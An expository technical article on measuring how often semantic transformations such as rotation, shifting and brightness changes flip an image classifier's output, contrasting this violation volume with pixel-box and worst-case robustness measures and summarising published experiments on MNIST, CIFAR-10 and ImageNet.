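# Measuring the share of rotations, shifts and lighting changes that flip a neural network's output

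## What is measured: the share of settings that change a network's output

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one class from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values that a training procedure fits to example images. The network receives an image as a list of pixel values, usually between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). A 28 × 28 grey image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 values. A 299 × 299 colour photograph has 268,203, because each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. The network computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score.

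Small changes to an image can change a neural network's output. Much of the research on this problem deals with attackers who alter each pixel separately, but a slightly tilted camera or a cloud passing over the sun changes all the pixels together. A *semantic transformation* is a change of this second kind that people can name, such as rotation, shift or brightening, and that a few settings determine completely. Its *parameter range* is the set of allowed settings, for example all angles from -30 to 30 degrees. The *violation volume* of an image is the share of the parameter range on which the network's output changes. If an image has a violation volume of 0.05 under rotation, the output changes at 5% of the angles in the range.

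### From a setting to a new image

Write $x$ for the original image, $\theta$ for the settings and $T(x,\theta)$ for the transformed image. Programs compute geometric transformations backwards. To fill the pixel at position $(u,v)$ of the new image, with $u$ running to the right and $v$ upwards from the centre, the program works out which point of the old image lands there. Every new pixel then gets exactly one value, whereas pushing the old pixels forward would leave gaps and collisions. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, give the source points, here in slightly simpler notation:

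| Transformation | Settings | Source point for the new pixel $(u,v)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle $\varphi$ | $(u\cos\varphi + v\sin\varphi,\; v\cos\varphi - u\sin\varphi)$ |
| Translation (shift) | distances $p$ and $q$ | $(u-p,\; v-q)$ |
| Scaling | factor $s$ | $(u/s,\; v/s)$ |

The source point seldom falls exactly on an old pixel, so the program needs an *interpolation* rule to give it a value. The usual one is bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. If pixel $(m,n)$ of the old image sits at position $(u_m,v_n)$ and has the value $x_{m,n}$, the value at any point $(u,v)$ is

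$$I(u,v)=\sum_{m,n} x_{m,n}\,\max(0,\,1-|u-u_m|)\,\max(0,\,1-|v-v_n|).$$

Each factor falls to zero one pixel away, so at most four terms count. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues work through one pixel of a digit under a 45-degree rotation. Their pixels have odd whole-number coordinates, and the source point of the pixel at (5, 1) is about (2.83, 4.24). The nearest original pixel, at (3, 5), gets 57% of the weight, its neighbour at (3, 3) gets 35%, and the other two corners share the remaining 8 or 9%. The rotated pixel's value is then about 0.30. At smaller rotations of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 radians, the same pixel has the values 0.98, 0.92 and 0.44, so it changes smoothly but not linearly with the angle.

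Interpolation can blur an image. Shifting an image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by half a pixel makes every new pixel the average of a black one and a white one, so the stripes turn into plain grey. A network whose output changes at that setting may be reacting to the blur rather than the shift. The loss of detail is also permanent, since rotating an image and then rotating it back does not generally restore the original pixels.

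Some source points near the edges lie outside the old image, so a study must also choose how to fill the empty space. Most work on geometric robustness fills it with zeros, which appear black. In *TSS* (2020), a paper on certifying robustness to particular transformations, the value drops to 0 as soon as the source point leaves the frame, whereas under the formula above it fades out over the width of one pixel. Yang and colleagues also explain how to repeat the border pixels instead, and *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) shows fooling transformations under reflection padding, which mirrors the image at its edge. Zero filling is nearly invisible on MNIST, where the background is already black, but rotating a photograph leaves black triangles in the corners that may never have appeared in the network's training data. The interpolation and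 filling rules are therefore part of $T$, and two studies with the same range of angles but different rules measure slightly different things.

Lighting is simpler. Brightness adds a number $b$ to every pixel value and contrast multiplies every value by a factor $c$, with a cut at both ends to keep the result between 0 and 1:

$$x' = \min\big(1,\max(0,\;c\,x+b)\big).$$

Clipping pixel values at 1 loses detail. With a brightness shift of $b=0.2$, pixels of 0.85 and 0.95 both become 1. When an image gets both a geometric change and a lighting change, Balunović and colleagues find each pixel's source point, interpolate its value, and then apply contrast and brightness.

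### The violation volume of one image

Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for the image $x$, and let $\rho$ be a probability distribution over the parameter range, the *reference distribution*. The violation volume is

$$V(x)=\Pr_{\theta\sim\rho}\big[f(T(x,\theta))\neq f(x)\big].$$

The settings at which the inequality holds form the *violating region*. If $\rho$ is uniform, $V(x)$ is the size of that region divided by the size of the whole range. Size means length when one parameter varies, area when two vary, and volume when three vary. Suppose the allowed angles run from -30 to 30 degrees and the output changes only between 18 and 21 degrees. Then $V(x)=3/60=0.05$. A distribution that puts more weight on small angles would give a smaller value for the same network and image.

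Some networks return a number, such as a steering angle, and a tiny change in it is harmless. For these networks, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, count a setting as a violation only if the new output differs from the old one by more than a tolerance $t$. This condition goes inside the brackets in the definition of $V$, which is otherwise unchanged.

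The *probabilistic robustness* of the network at $x$ is $1 - V(x)$, the probability that its output stays the same under a randomly drawn perturbation. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) describes it as the proportion of perturbed inputs that keep their label. *CC-Cert* (2021) gives a method for bounding $V(x)$, the probability that a random transformation changes a classifier's prediction. *Worst-case robustness* is a stricter requirement. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (2018) defines a version for image transformations, in which the output must be the same at every setting in the range.

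Worst-case robustness implies $V(x)=0$. Under a uniform distribution, the converse also holds, leaving ties aside, if the scores vary continuously with the angle. If another class scores strictly higher at 12 degrees, it also scores higher at angles slightly to either side, so the output changes over a range of angles, though possibly a very small one, and $V(x)>0$. Without continuity, the output could change at exactly 12 degrees and nowhere else, which would leave $V(x)$ at zero because a single angle has zero probability.

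$V$ compares the network's output with its own earlier output, so nobody has to know what the image really shows. A close relative uses the true label $y$ instead:

$$E(x)=\Pr_{\theta\sim\rho}\big[f(T(x,\theta))\neq y\big].$$

If the network labels the original image correctly, then $f(x)=y$, so $V$ and $E$ are equal. They can differ when it labels the original incorrectly. For example, if the network outputs "cat" for a photograph of a dog at every angle, $V$ is 0 and $E$ is 1. If it outputs "cat" for the upright photograph and for half of the angles, and "dog" for the other half, both numbers are 0.5, but $V$ counts the correct "dog" outputs as violations, while $E$ counts the "cat" outputs.

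The averages of $V$ and $E$ over a test set differ by at most the share of images that the network misclassifies before any transformation. That share is negligible for MNIST, where good networks make almost no errors. The ImageNet network that Engstrom and colleagues tested, a classifier of everyday photographs, had an accuracy of 76%, so its two averages could differ by up to 24 percentage points.

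The literature does not consistently distinguish a changed output from a wrong one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, give a formula that counts agreement with the true label but describe it as the probability that the prediction stays unchanged. Engstrom and colleagues define a fooling image as one that changes the network's output but report accuracy against the true labels. Balunović and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by discarding every image that the network misclassifies before any transformation, so their results cover only the remaining images.

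### One image, the average, and the vulnerable share

$V(x)$ belongs to a single image, while published results usually concern a whole test set, and there are two common ways to get from one to the other. The *average violation volume* is the mean of $V(x)$ over the test images. The *vulnerable share* is the fraction of test images with $V(x)$ above zero. Four images are enough to show how far apart they can be:

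| Image | $V(x)$ | Does any setting change the output? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 0.02 | yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | yes |
| **Test set** | **average 13%** | **vulnerable share 50%** |

The average violation volume in the table is 13%, although no single image has that value, and nearly all of it comes from image 4. If retraining removed all of image 3's violations, the average would fall only from 13% to 12.5%, but the vulnerable share would fall from 50% to 25%. Four images with $V=0.13$ each would have the same average as the set in the table, but a vulnerable share of 100%.

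The average cannot exceed the vulnerable share, because an image that is not vulnerable adds nothing to the average and a vulnerable one adds at most its full weight. Similarly, Wang and colleagues prove that worst-case robustness is no higher than probabilistic robustness when both are averaged over the data. Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines it as the fraction of test images for which no perturbation fools the network. If the network labels all four toy images correctly, its robust accuracy is 50% and its average probabilistic robustness is 87%.

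Random settings give an unbiased estimate of the average, even if only a few are tested. But the vulnerable share comes out too low whenever the search misses a small violating region, and ten random settings would miss the one in image 3 about 82% of the time.

An early experiment shows the same gap on real networks. In *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, Fawzi and Frossard drew random distortions of MNIST digits from a chosen distribution and averaged the network's confidence in the true label. This score is similar to $1-E$, but it also falls when confidence drops without changing the predicted label. Their best network scored 0.96 for mild distortions and 0.90 for medium ones. Yet when they sampled more heavily from settings where confidence was low, they found fairly small distortions that changed the predicted label of a 2 to 7, 8 or 3, although a person would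 have had little trouble reading the images.

One compromise is to tolerate a limited share of errors. In *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), a network is probabilistically robust at an image if the share of the image's neighbours that it misclassifies is at most $\kappa$, a limit below one half. With $\kappa=0.05$, three of the four toy images pass, and with $\kappa=0.01$ only two do. The same paper objects that no finite number of samples can settle whether this condition holds, so a practical guarantee becomes a probability about a probability about a probability. This objection is fair when random sampling is the only option, but it is weaker for transformations with one or two settings, where some methods compute or bound $V(x)$ without sampling.

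### The smallest transformation that fools a network

Other measures record how far an image has to move before the output first changes, which requires a distance between transformations. A distance between settings would have to add degrees of rotation to pixels of shift. A distance between the pixel values of the two images avoids this, but it can stop growing as the image moves farther. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) illustrates this with a small object on an empty background. Once the object no longer overlaps its old position, moving it farther doesn't increase the pixel distance, so a slight shift and a large shift with a rotation can count as equally far.

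Their solution is the *geodesic distance*: the length of the shortest path from the original to the transformed image that passes only through transformed versions of the same image. Along the path one adds up the small pixel changes from each image to the next, so a long journey counts as long even if its two ends look equally different from each other as those of a short one. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, use the same distance $d$ and define the score of an image as

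$$\Delta(x)=\min_{\theta:\;f(T(x,\theta))\neq f(x)}\;\frac{d\big(x,\,T(x,\theta)\big)}{\lVert x\rVert},$$

where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. They average it over many images, and a higher average means a sturdier network.

Finding the smallest transformation that changes the label is the hard part. Manitest checks a grid of settings in order of distance from the original image and stops at the first one that changes the label. ManiFool, the method of Kanbak and colleagues, instead takes small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the lead of the current class. On 1,000 MNIST images, with shifts, rotation and scaling combined, Manitest gave an average score of 1.25 and took 29.5 seconds per image, while ManiFool gave 1.26 and took 3.1 seconds. For shifts alone, Manitest scored 1.54 and ManiFool 1.68. The scores tend to be too high because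 a search that misses the nearest fooling transformation reports one farther away.

$\Delta$ and $V$ can rank two networks in opposite orders. Suppose the angles again run from -30 to 30 degrees, and the output of network A changes only between 5 and 6 degrees, while that of network B changes everywhere from 20 to 30. Network A is weaker by the smallest fooling transformation, since 5 degrees are enough, but B is weaker by violation volume, which is 1/6 for B and 1/60 for A. A plot by Fawzi and Frossard shows both quantities. Its axes are rotation and scale, and it is white wherever a classifier still recognises a particular digit 4. $\Delta$ depends only on the non-white point with the smallest geodesic distance from the centre. With a uniform distribution over the plotted range, $V$ is the share of the plot that is not white.

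Kanbak and colleagues also define a score for random transformations, which is closer to $V$. It is the smallest distance at which random transformations of exactly that length change the label at least half the time. They computed both scores for several ImageNet networks. Networks that did well on one score generally did well on the other, but the rankings did not match exactly. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 were more robust to random transformations than the VGG networks. After they fine-tuned a network on the worst transformations ManiFool could find, it also made considerably fewer errors on random ones.

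Engstrom and colleagues object that the geodesic score is harder to interpret than a plain range of settings. A rotation of 30 degrees is easier to picture than a path 1.25 times as long as the norm of the image. They also doubt that a method that takes small steps gets close to the true minimum, because in their tests the network's error had many separate peaks across rotations and shifts. However, $\Delta$ needs neither limits on the settings nor a reference distribution, both of which $V$ requires. $V$ does not depend on the units of the settings, so measuring the angles in radians instead of degrees leaves the share unchanged.

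## Why a pixel box gives extreme values and a few parameters need not

The definition of violation volume works for any set of changes with a probability distribution, including changes that nobody could name. Research on attackers often uses a *pixel box*, the set of all images in which each pixel differs from the original by at most a fixed amount, independently of the others. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed the violating share of such a region as a measure of robustness. They objected that yes-or-no verification doesn't measure how robust a network is once a single counterexample exists. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still builds on their measure. But with thousands of pixels, the share is often so close to zero that it barely distinguishes one network from another, for reasons that a linear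 classifier illustrates.

### One classifier in both spaces

Suppose, for example, that a classifier takes an image with $d$ pixel values, multiplies each value by the same positive weight $w$, adds up the results and subtracts a threshold. It outputs "day" if this score is positive and "night" otherwise. Each pixel value may move by at most $e$, and all of them lie far enough from 0 and 1 that none has to be clipped.

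If pixel $i$ changes by $\delta_i$, the score changes by $w\sum_i\delta_i$. The largest possible drop is $edw$, when every pixel gets darker by $e$. Suppose the original image has a score of half that, $edw/2$. This is its *margin*, the amount the score can lose before the output changes. An attacker who controls every pixel needs to darken each one by only $e/2$ to use up the margin. Darkening each one by $e$ exactly reverses the score, to $-edw/2$. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses this construction to produce fooling inputs for linear classifiers.

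Now draw each $\delta_i$ independently and uniformly between $-e$ and $e$. The output changes only if the $\delta_i$ add up to $-ed/2$ or less. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a sum of independent, bounded quantities strays far from its mean. For $d$ quantities with mean zero, each within an interval of length $2e$, it gives

$$\Pr\Big[\sum_i\delta_i\le -t\Big]\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{d\,(2e)^2}\right),$$

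and with $t=ed/2$ the right-hand side becomes $\exp(-d/8)$. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the violating share of its pixel box is at most $\exp(-384)$, which is below $10^{-166}$. The true share is smaller still, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each $\delta_i$ and not its uniform distribution.

The share is so small because random changes mostly cancel, as some pixels get brighter and others get darker. The standard deviation of the change in score is $ew\sqrt{d/3}$, which is $32ew$ for $d = 3{,}072$. The margin is $1536ew$, or 48 standard deviations.

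Varying only the brightness, over the same range, gives a very different share. A setting $b$ between $-e$ and $e$ changes the score by $dwb$, so the output flips whenever $b\le -e/2$, which is exactly 25% of the settings. The pixels' effects on the score don't cancel, because all the pixels change by the same amount. The brightness settings lie along a diagonal of the pixel box, and one end is the corner that an attacker would choose.

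A margin of half the worst-case shift was an arbitrary choice. If the margin is a fraction $m$ of that shift, the violating share is at most $\exp(-m^2d/2)$ for the pixel box and exactly $(1-m)/2$ for brightness. For 3,072 values, with the normal approximation in the rows for 1%, 2% and 5%:

| Margin as a share of the worst-case shift | Violating share of the pixel box | Violating share of the brightness range |
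|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | about 17% | 49.5% |
| 2% | about 3% | 49% |
| 5% | about 0.0001% | 47.5% |
| 50% | below $10^{-166}$ | 25% |
| 90% | below $10^{-540}$ | 5% |

The pixel-box share falls from a half to a millionth as the margin grows by only five percentage points. Sampling the box could not distinguish a margin of 50% from one of 90%, although the two are very different. According to *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), which also covers the top of the table, the discrepancy between random and adversarial changes disappears if the typical distance to the decision boundary approaches zero as the dimension grows.

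### Weights of alternating sign

A brightness test can miss failures that an attacker can cause by changing pixels separately. For example, we can flip the sign of every second weight, so that half the weights are $w$ and half are $-w$, and adjust the threshold until the margin is $edw/2$ again. Brightening the image now raises half of the terms and lowers the other half by the same amount, so the score doesn't change and the violating share under brightness is zero. An attacker can still succeed by darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative ones. The violating share of the pixel box is the same for both classifiers, because a random $\delta_i$ is as likely to be positive as negative, even though the original classifier fails at a quarter of all brightness settings and the new one fails at none.

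The violating shares for the box and for brightness do not bound each other. With equal weights, brightness has a share of 25% and the box almost nothing. With alternating weights and a margin of 1%, the box has a share of 17% and brightness has zero. The brightness settings form a line, which has zero volume in a box of two or more dimensions, so a network's output could change along half of that line without adding anything to the box's share. Webb and colleagues acknowledge the general point that the counterexamples may all lie in a set of zero probability. Rotations trace a curve, which also has zero volume, and they can leave the box entirely. A turn of a few degrees can change a pixel at the edge of an object from black to white, which takes the image out of any small box.

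### Random against worst-case change for any weights

For a linear classifier with weights $w_1,\dots,w_d$, three formulas describe how far the score can move:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Worst case in the pixel box | $e\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1=\sum_i\lvert w_i\rvert$ |
| Random point of the pixel box | standard deviation $e\lVert w\rVert_2/\sqrt3$, where $\lVert w\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ |
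| Brightness | at most $e\,\lvert\sum_i w_i\rvert$ |

The ratio $\lVert w\rVert_1/\lVert w\rVert_2$ lies between 1 and $\sqrt d$, and equals $\sqrt d$ when all the weights have the same size, as in both worked examples. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) compare the smallest pixel box that contains a fooling image with the box in which a chosen small share of images changes the output. Up to constants, the second box is larger by a factor of this ratio. For weights that point in a random direction, the ratio is about $0.8\sqrt d$, or 44 for a 32 × 32 colour image.

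The exception is when only one pixel has a non-zero weight. The ratio is then 1 and the problem is one-dimensional. With a margin of half the worst-case shift, the violating share of the box would be 25%, however many other pixels the image has. A large number of pixels therefore forces the share to an extreme only if the score adds up many independent changes of similar weight, as most image classifiers probably do.

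The worst-case half of this comparison goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They observed that an attacker who moves every pixel by $e$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score in proportion to the number of pixels, while the expected effect of zero-mean noise is zero. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on attacked ones with $e=0.25$. They also trained a neural network on digits perturbed at random within the box, but this gave almost no protection against attacks at the corners. Its error rate under attack was 86% or 90%, depending on the kind of noise, against 89% for a network without such training and 18% for one trained on attacked images.

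Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) distinguished random from adversarial robustness for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the distinction to nonlinear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers*. They measured changes by Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. A change in a random direction must be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest change that fools the classifier. If an attacker can choose the best direction within a random $m$-dimensional subspace, the factor falls to about $\sqrt{d/m}$. On ImageNet, $\sqrt d$ is about 400, but choosing within a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions reduces the factor to about 10.

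This $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule applies to random directions, so it does not predict the effect of named transformations, whose directions are not random. In the worked examples, a brightness change is as damaging as the best attack for one classifier and harmless for the other. Fawzi and colleagues also tried a structured subspace, made of shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". Adding an imperceptible mixture of these words to a photograph changed the label a network gave it.

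The contrast also appears in regression, where a model predicts a number. For a linear model with normally distributed inputs, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that the gap between probabilistic robustness and ordinary performance vanishes as the dimension grows, while the gap for adversarial robustness remains.

### Where the linear picture stops applying

Deep networks are not linear, so the formula $\exp(-d/8)$ does not apply to them. The $\sqrt d$ gap only requires the decision boundary, where the two highest scores are equal, to be nearly flat close to the image. Fawzi and colleagues tested their rule on 1,000 images for each of several networks. For two ImageNet networks of the VGG family, the measured distance averaged between 1.00 and 1.04 times the predicted distance, for subspaces ranging from the full dimension down to a hundredth of it.

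Their proof needs a far flatter boundary for a single random direction than for these subspaces, since the permitted curvature shrinks in proportion to $m/d$. They relied on two-dimensional slices rather than measuring the curvature in the full space. Franceschi and colleagues provide better evidence for pure noise. They predicted how large a box must be before 1.5% of it changes the output of VGG-19, and the prediction was accurate on 200 ImageNet images. They also found that most images keep their label when each colour value is stored with 3 bits, which leaves eight levels and visibly damages the picture.

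Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, studied networks built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged, so the networks are linear in pieces. They computed every piece on the straight line from an image to its attacked version and found that the line crosses many of them, more than a line of the same length in a random direction. On average, the slope at the original image differed from the slopes along the way by more than 250%. This contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' assumption that the network is linear near an image, but the boundary can still be flat, because the scores can bend many times before reaching it.

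Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, object that nobody can verify such conditions on the boundary, and that the constants in Franceschi and colleagues' result could be arbitrarily large or small. Their own method needs neither. Inside the box, it finds a linear function with weights $A$ that never exceeds the lead of the current class over a rival class. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the share on which that rival wins to

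$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2e^2\lVert A\rVert_2^2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the value of the linear function at the original image and must not be negative. For the day-and-night classifier this is $\exp(-d/8)$ again.

The guaranteed gains on real networks are much smaller than the linear theory suggests. Weng and colleagues compared the largest $e$ they could certify with no violations to the largest they could certify with a violating share of up to 0.01%. For a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 units per layer, allowing these violations raised $e$ from 0.032 to 0.056, a gain of 76%. For a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs, the gain was 11%. By the same formula, a linear classifier with randomly directed weights could tolerate an $e$ about five times as large on MNIST and ten times as large on CIFAR-10. Much of the shortfall probably comes from the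 linear bounds, which get looser with every layer, rather than from the networks themselves.

A more recent result covers deep ReLU networks directly. Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, considers a network with $n$ units and a yes-or-no output, and adds noise of Euclidean length $r$ in a uniformly random direction. She proves that the output stays the same with a probability of at least

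$$1-n\exp\!\left(-\frac{a^2d}{2r^2}\right).$$

Here $a$ is the distance from the image to the nearest border between two of the network's linear pieces, whether or not the output changes there. With 10,000 units and $d=3072$, the guarantee is about 99.8% if $a$ is a tenth of $r$. If $a$ is a twentieth of $r$, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Sotoudeh and Thakur's crowded lines suggest that $a$ is often small. Kůrková's proof also assumes noise on a sphere, not in a box, and does not extend to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

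The bound bears on a conjecture by Szegedy and co-authors that adversarial images have extremely low probability yet lie arbitrarily close to nearly every image, as fractions do to every number. Kůrková's result supports the low probability but refutes the closeness for ReLU networks, because almost every image has a neighbourhood in which the output is constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that even a small set of errors on a high-dimensional sphere can lie close to most points. It cautions that geometric explanations like this are unlikely to account for practical attacks by themselves, because real images are probably more structured than points on a sphere.

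Webb and colleagues used a special sampling method to measure the violating share on real networks. Their program draws random images from the box, keeps the tenth that come closest to a violation, spreads copies of them around at random and repeats until it reaches the violations. The product of the fractions kept estimates the share. They stopped at $\exp(-250)$, or about $10^{-109}$, and treated anything smaller as zero, so they would have recorded the day-and-night classifier as having no violations. For a convolutional MNIST network without robustness training, most of 50 test images already counted as robust at $e=0.1$. The measure was more informative at 0.2 and 0.3, where it registered gains and losses during robustness training. A larger box can thus make the share large enough to measure, but the share then describes resistance to heavy static.

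### The problem returns as parameters are added

In the equal-weight example, the pixel values can be divided into $k$ groups of the same size, each with its own brightness setting. A plain brightness change is the case $k = 1$, and the pixel box is the case $k = 3{,}072$. The violating share is 25% with one group and 7% with separate settings for red, green and blue. It falls to about 0.0005% with 24 settings, when each colour is also cut into eight horizontal strips, and to below $10^{-166}$ with 3,072. The worst corner is the same image in every case, but as $k$ grows, more independent settings have to lower the score together for it to fall far enough.

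Extra parameters can also create failures. The classifier with alternating weights is immune to a single brightness setting, but it becomes vulnerable when pixels with positive weights and pixels with negative weights have separate settings. If a study adds a parameter and keeps the old settings available, worst-case robustness can only stay the same or get worse, while the violating share may fall.

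A simple calculation shows how fast this can happen with any kind of transformation. Suppose the output changes only when every parameter lies in the bad half of its range:

| Parameters | Violating share | Evaluations for a grid with ten values per axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1,000 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1 million |
| 20 | about one millionth | $10^{20}$ |

Rotation, two shifts, scaling, brightness and contrast already make six parameters. At a million images per second, the grid for 20 parameters would take about three million years. Random sampling avoids this growth in computing time, though it needs more samples as violations get rarer.

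The share does not have to shrink in this way. If the output changes whenever brightness is in the lowest quarter of its range, whatever the other settings are, the violating share is 25% with either six parameters or twenty. But the share can also be extremely small with only a few parameters. Webb and colleagues also tested a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of the 500 properties they checked, 172 had violations, and for eight of these, ten billion random samples included no violations.

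## A grid over rotations and shifts

With only three parameters, it is practical to test a network at every combination of widely spaced settings. Engstrom and colleagues did this for rotation, horizontal shift and vertical shift together. They allowed angles of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. Their grid combines 31 angles, two degrees apart, with five shifts in each direction, so each image has 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 settings, including the one that leaves it unchanged. They also tested each network at one random setting per image and at the worst of ten random settings. The networks were a small convolutional network for MNIST and two ResNets, a widely used family of deep convolutional networks, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With ordinary training, their accuracies were:

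| Tested on | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random setting | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Worst of ten random settings | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Worst of the 775 grid points | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

### From accuracy to violation volume

These accuracies use the true labels, so they describe $E(x)$, the share of settings at which the network's output is wrong, rather than $V(x)$. At one random setting, the network is right about image $x$ with probability $1-E(x)$. If ten settings are drawn independently, it is right at all of them with probability $(1-E(x))^{10}$. An image with $E(x)=0.2$ survives ten draws with probability $0.8^{10}\approx 0.11$, so ten random tries find an error 89% of the time. The rows of the table therefore measure

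$$A_1=\operatorname{mean}\,(1-E),\qquad A_{10}\approx\operatorname{mean}\,(1-E)^{10},\qquad A_{\text{grid}}=\text{share of images with no violating grid point}.$$

The second relation is approximate because the worst of the ten settings may be the one where the network has the lowest confidence in the true class. In that case, the network may occasionally be right at that setting and wrong at another of the ten.

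For random draws from $A_1$, the average of $E$ is 5.8% on MNIST, 39.1% on CIFAR-10 and 36.6% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is high partly because the network already misclassifies 24% of the unchanged photographs. All three averages are far larger than the tiny shares found in a pixel box, and they are easy to estimate. With 10,000 test images, one random draw per image estimates the average to within about one percentage point.

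The violating share was larger for rotations and shifts together than for either alone, although adding parameters can also shrink it. On CIFAR-10, $E$ averaged 11.5% for random shifts alone, 24.6% for random rotations alone and 39.1% for both together. On ImageNet, the figures were 26.8%, 32.1% and 36.6%. Apparently, a shift is more likely to flip the network's output if the image is also rotated, and a rotation is more likely to flip it if the image is also shifted.

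$A_1$ and $A_{10}$ are the first and tenth moments of the distribution of $1-E(x)$ over the test images, so together they show how unevenly the violations are spread. If every CIFAR-10 image had the same $E$ of 39.1%, only 0.7% of the images would survive ten draws, but 20.13% did. The same calculation for ImageNet gives 1.0%, while the measured share was 47.83%. If instead every image failed either everywhere or nowhere, $A_{10}$ would equal $A_1$. ImageNet is closer to this case than CIFAR-10 is.

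The tenth moment also limits how many images can be nearly safe. An image with $E(x)$ of 5% or less survives ten draws at least about 60% of the time. Only 20.13% of the CIFAR-10 images survived, so at most about a third can have an $E$ that small. The rest fail at more than 5% of the settings, so the network's 2.80% grid accuracy is not due to just a few unusual angles.

On MNIST, by contrast, the average of $E$ is below 6%, yet 74% of the digits have at least one violating grid point. At least 47% of the digits passed ten random draws but failed somewhere on the grid, so their violating regions are probably small. The network is therefore fairly adequate for ordinary tilted digits, but not where an attacker is expected.

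### Where the failures lie

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted how the violating grid points are distributed across the images that each network classifies correctly before any change. About 10% of the MNIST digits fail at 20% or more of the grid points. They write that most images have only a few transformations that fool the network, while a significant fraction fail at 20% or more. Given the bound above, this summary fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10.

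The share of violating grid points is likely to be somewhat higher than $E(x)$ under a uniform distribution. Of the 25 combinations of shifts on the grid, 16 have at least one shift at its limit, where failures are probably most common, while a uniform draw almost never lands exactly on the limit.

Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, estimated the share for each image using random rotations and shifts drawn from the same ranges. Their *neighbour accuracy* is the fraction of these transformed copies and the original that the network classifies correctly, which estimates $1-E(x)$. They found that the images with the lowest neighbour accuracy lie near class boundaries in the network's internal representation, and that the network assigns their transformed copies to several wrong classes rather than just one.

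That scatter can be used to spot weak images without knowing their labels. Zhong and colleagues transform each image at random and flag it if the network's predictions vary too much. Their best F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 99.1% for detecting images with a neighbour accuracy under 75%. The high score is partly expected, because the variety of predictions and the neighbour accuracy both summarise how the network labels random transformations. The method would miss an image that the network gives the same wrong label at every setting.

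Engstrom and colleagues marked the angles at which rotation alone fooled the network, for 50 random images from each dataset. Stretches of correct and incorrect angles alternate across the range, so a network that is right at both 10 and 20 degrees may be wrong in between. Testing only the largest rotations can therefore miss errors, and so can a grid, if a stretch of incorrect angles is narrow enough to fall between its points. On ImageNet, where neighbouring shifts on the grid are 12 pixels apart, grid accuracy may be well above true worst-case accuracy.

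The same irregularity makes gradient search work poorly here, though it is the standard attack when each pixel can change only within a fixed limit. The search starts at a random setting and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error. After 200 steps, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62.69%, no lower than the 60.93% left by a single random draw. On ImageNet, accuracy was 63.12% after the search and 63.39% after a single random draw. The search gets stuck on separate peaks in the error and, on MNIST, also in large flat areas. It did help on MNIST, lowering accuracy to 79.84%, but the worst of ten random draws lowered it further, to 73.32%.

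Random draws work much better over rotations and shifts than in a pixel box because the violating regions take up a sizeable part of a small space.

### Training on transformed images

The obvious remedy is *data augmentation*, which means rotating and shifting the training images at random. Engstrom and colleagues compared it with a stricter scheme, which draws ten random transformations of each training image and trains on the one with the largest error. The stricter scheme takes about six times as long as ordinary training.

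| Dataset | Training | Unchanged | One random setting | Worst grid point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | random transformations | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | worst of ten | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
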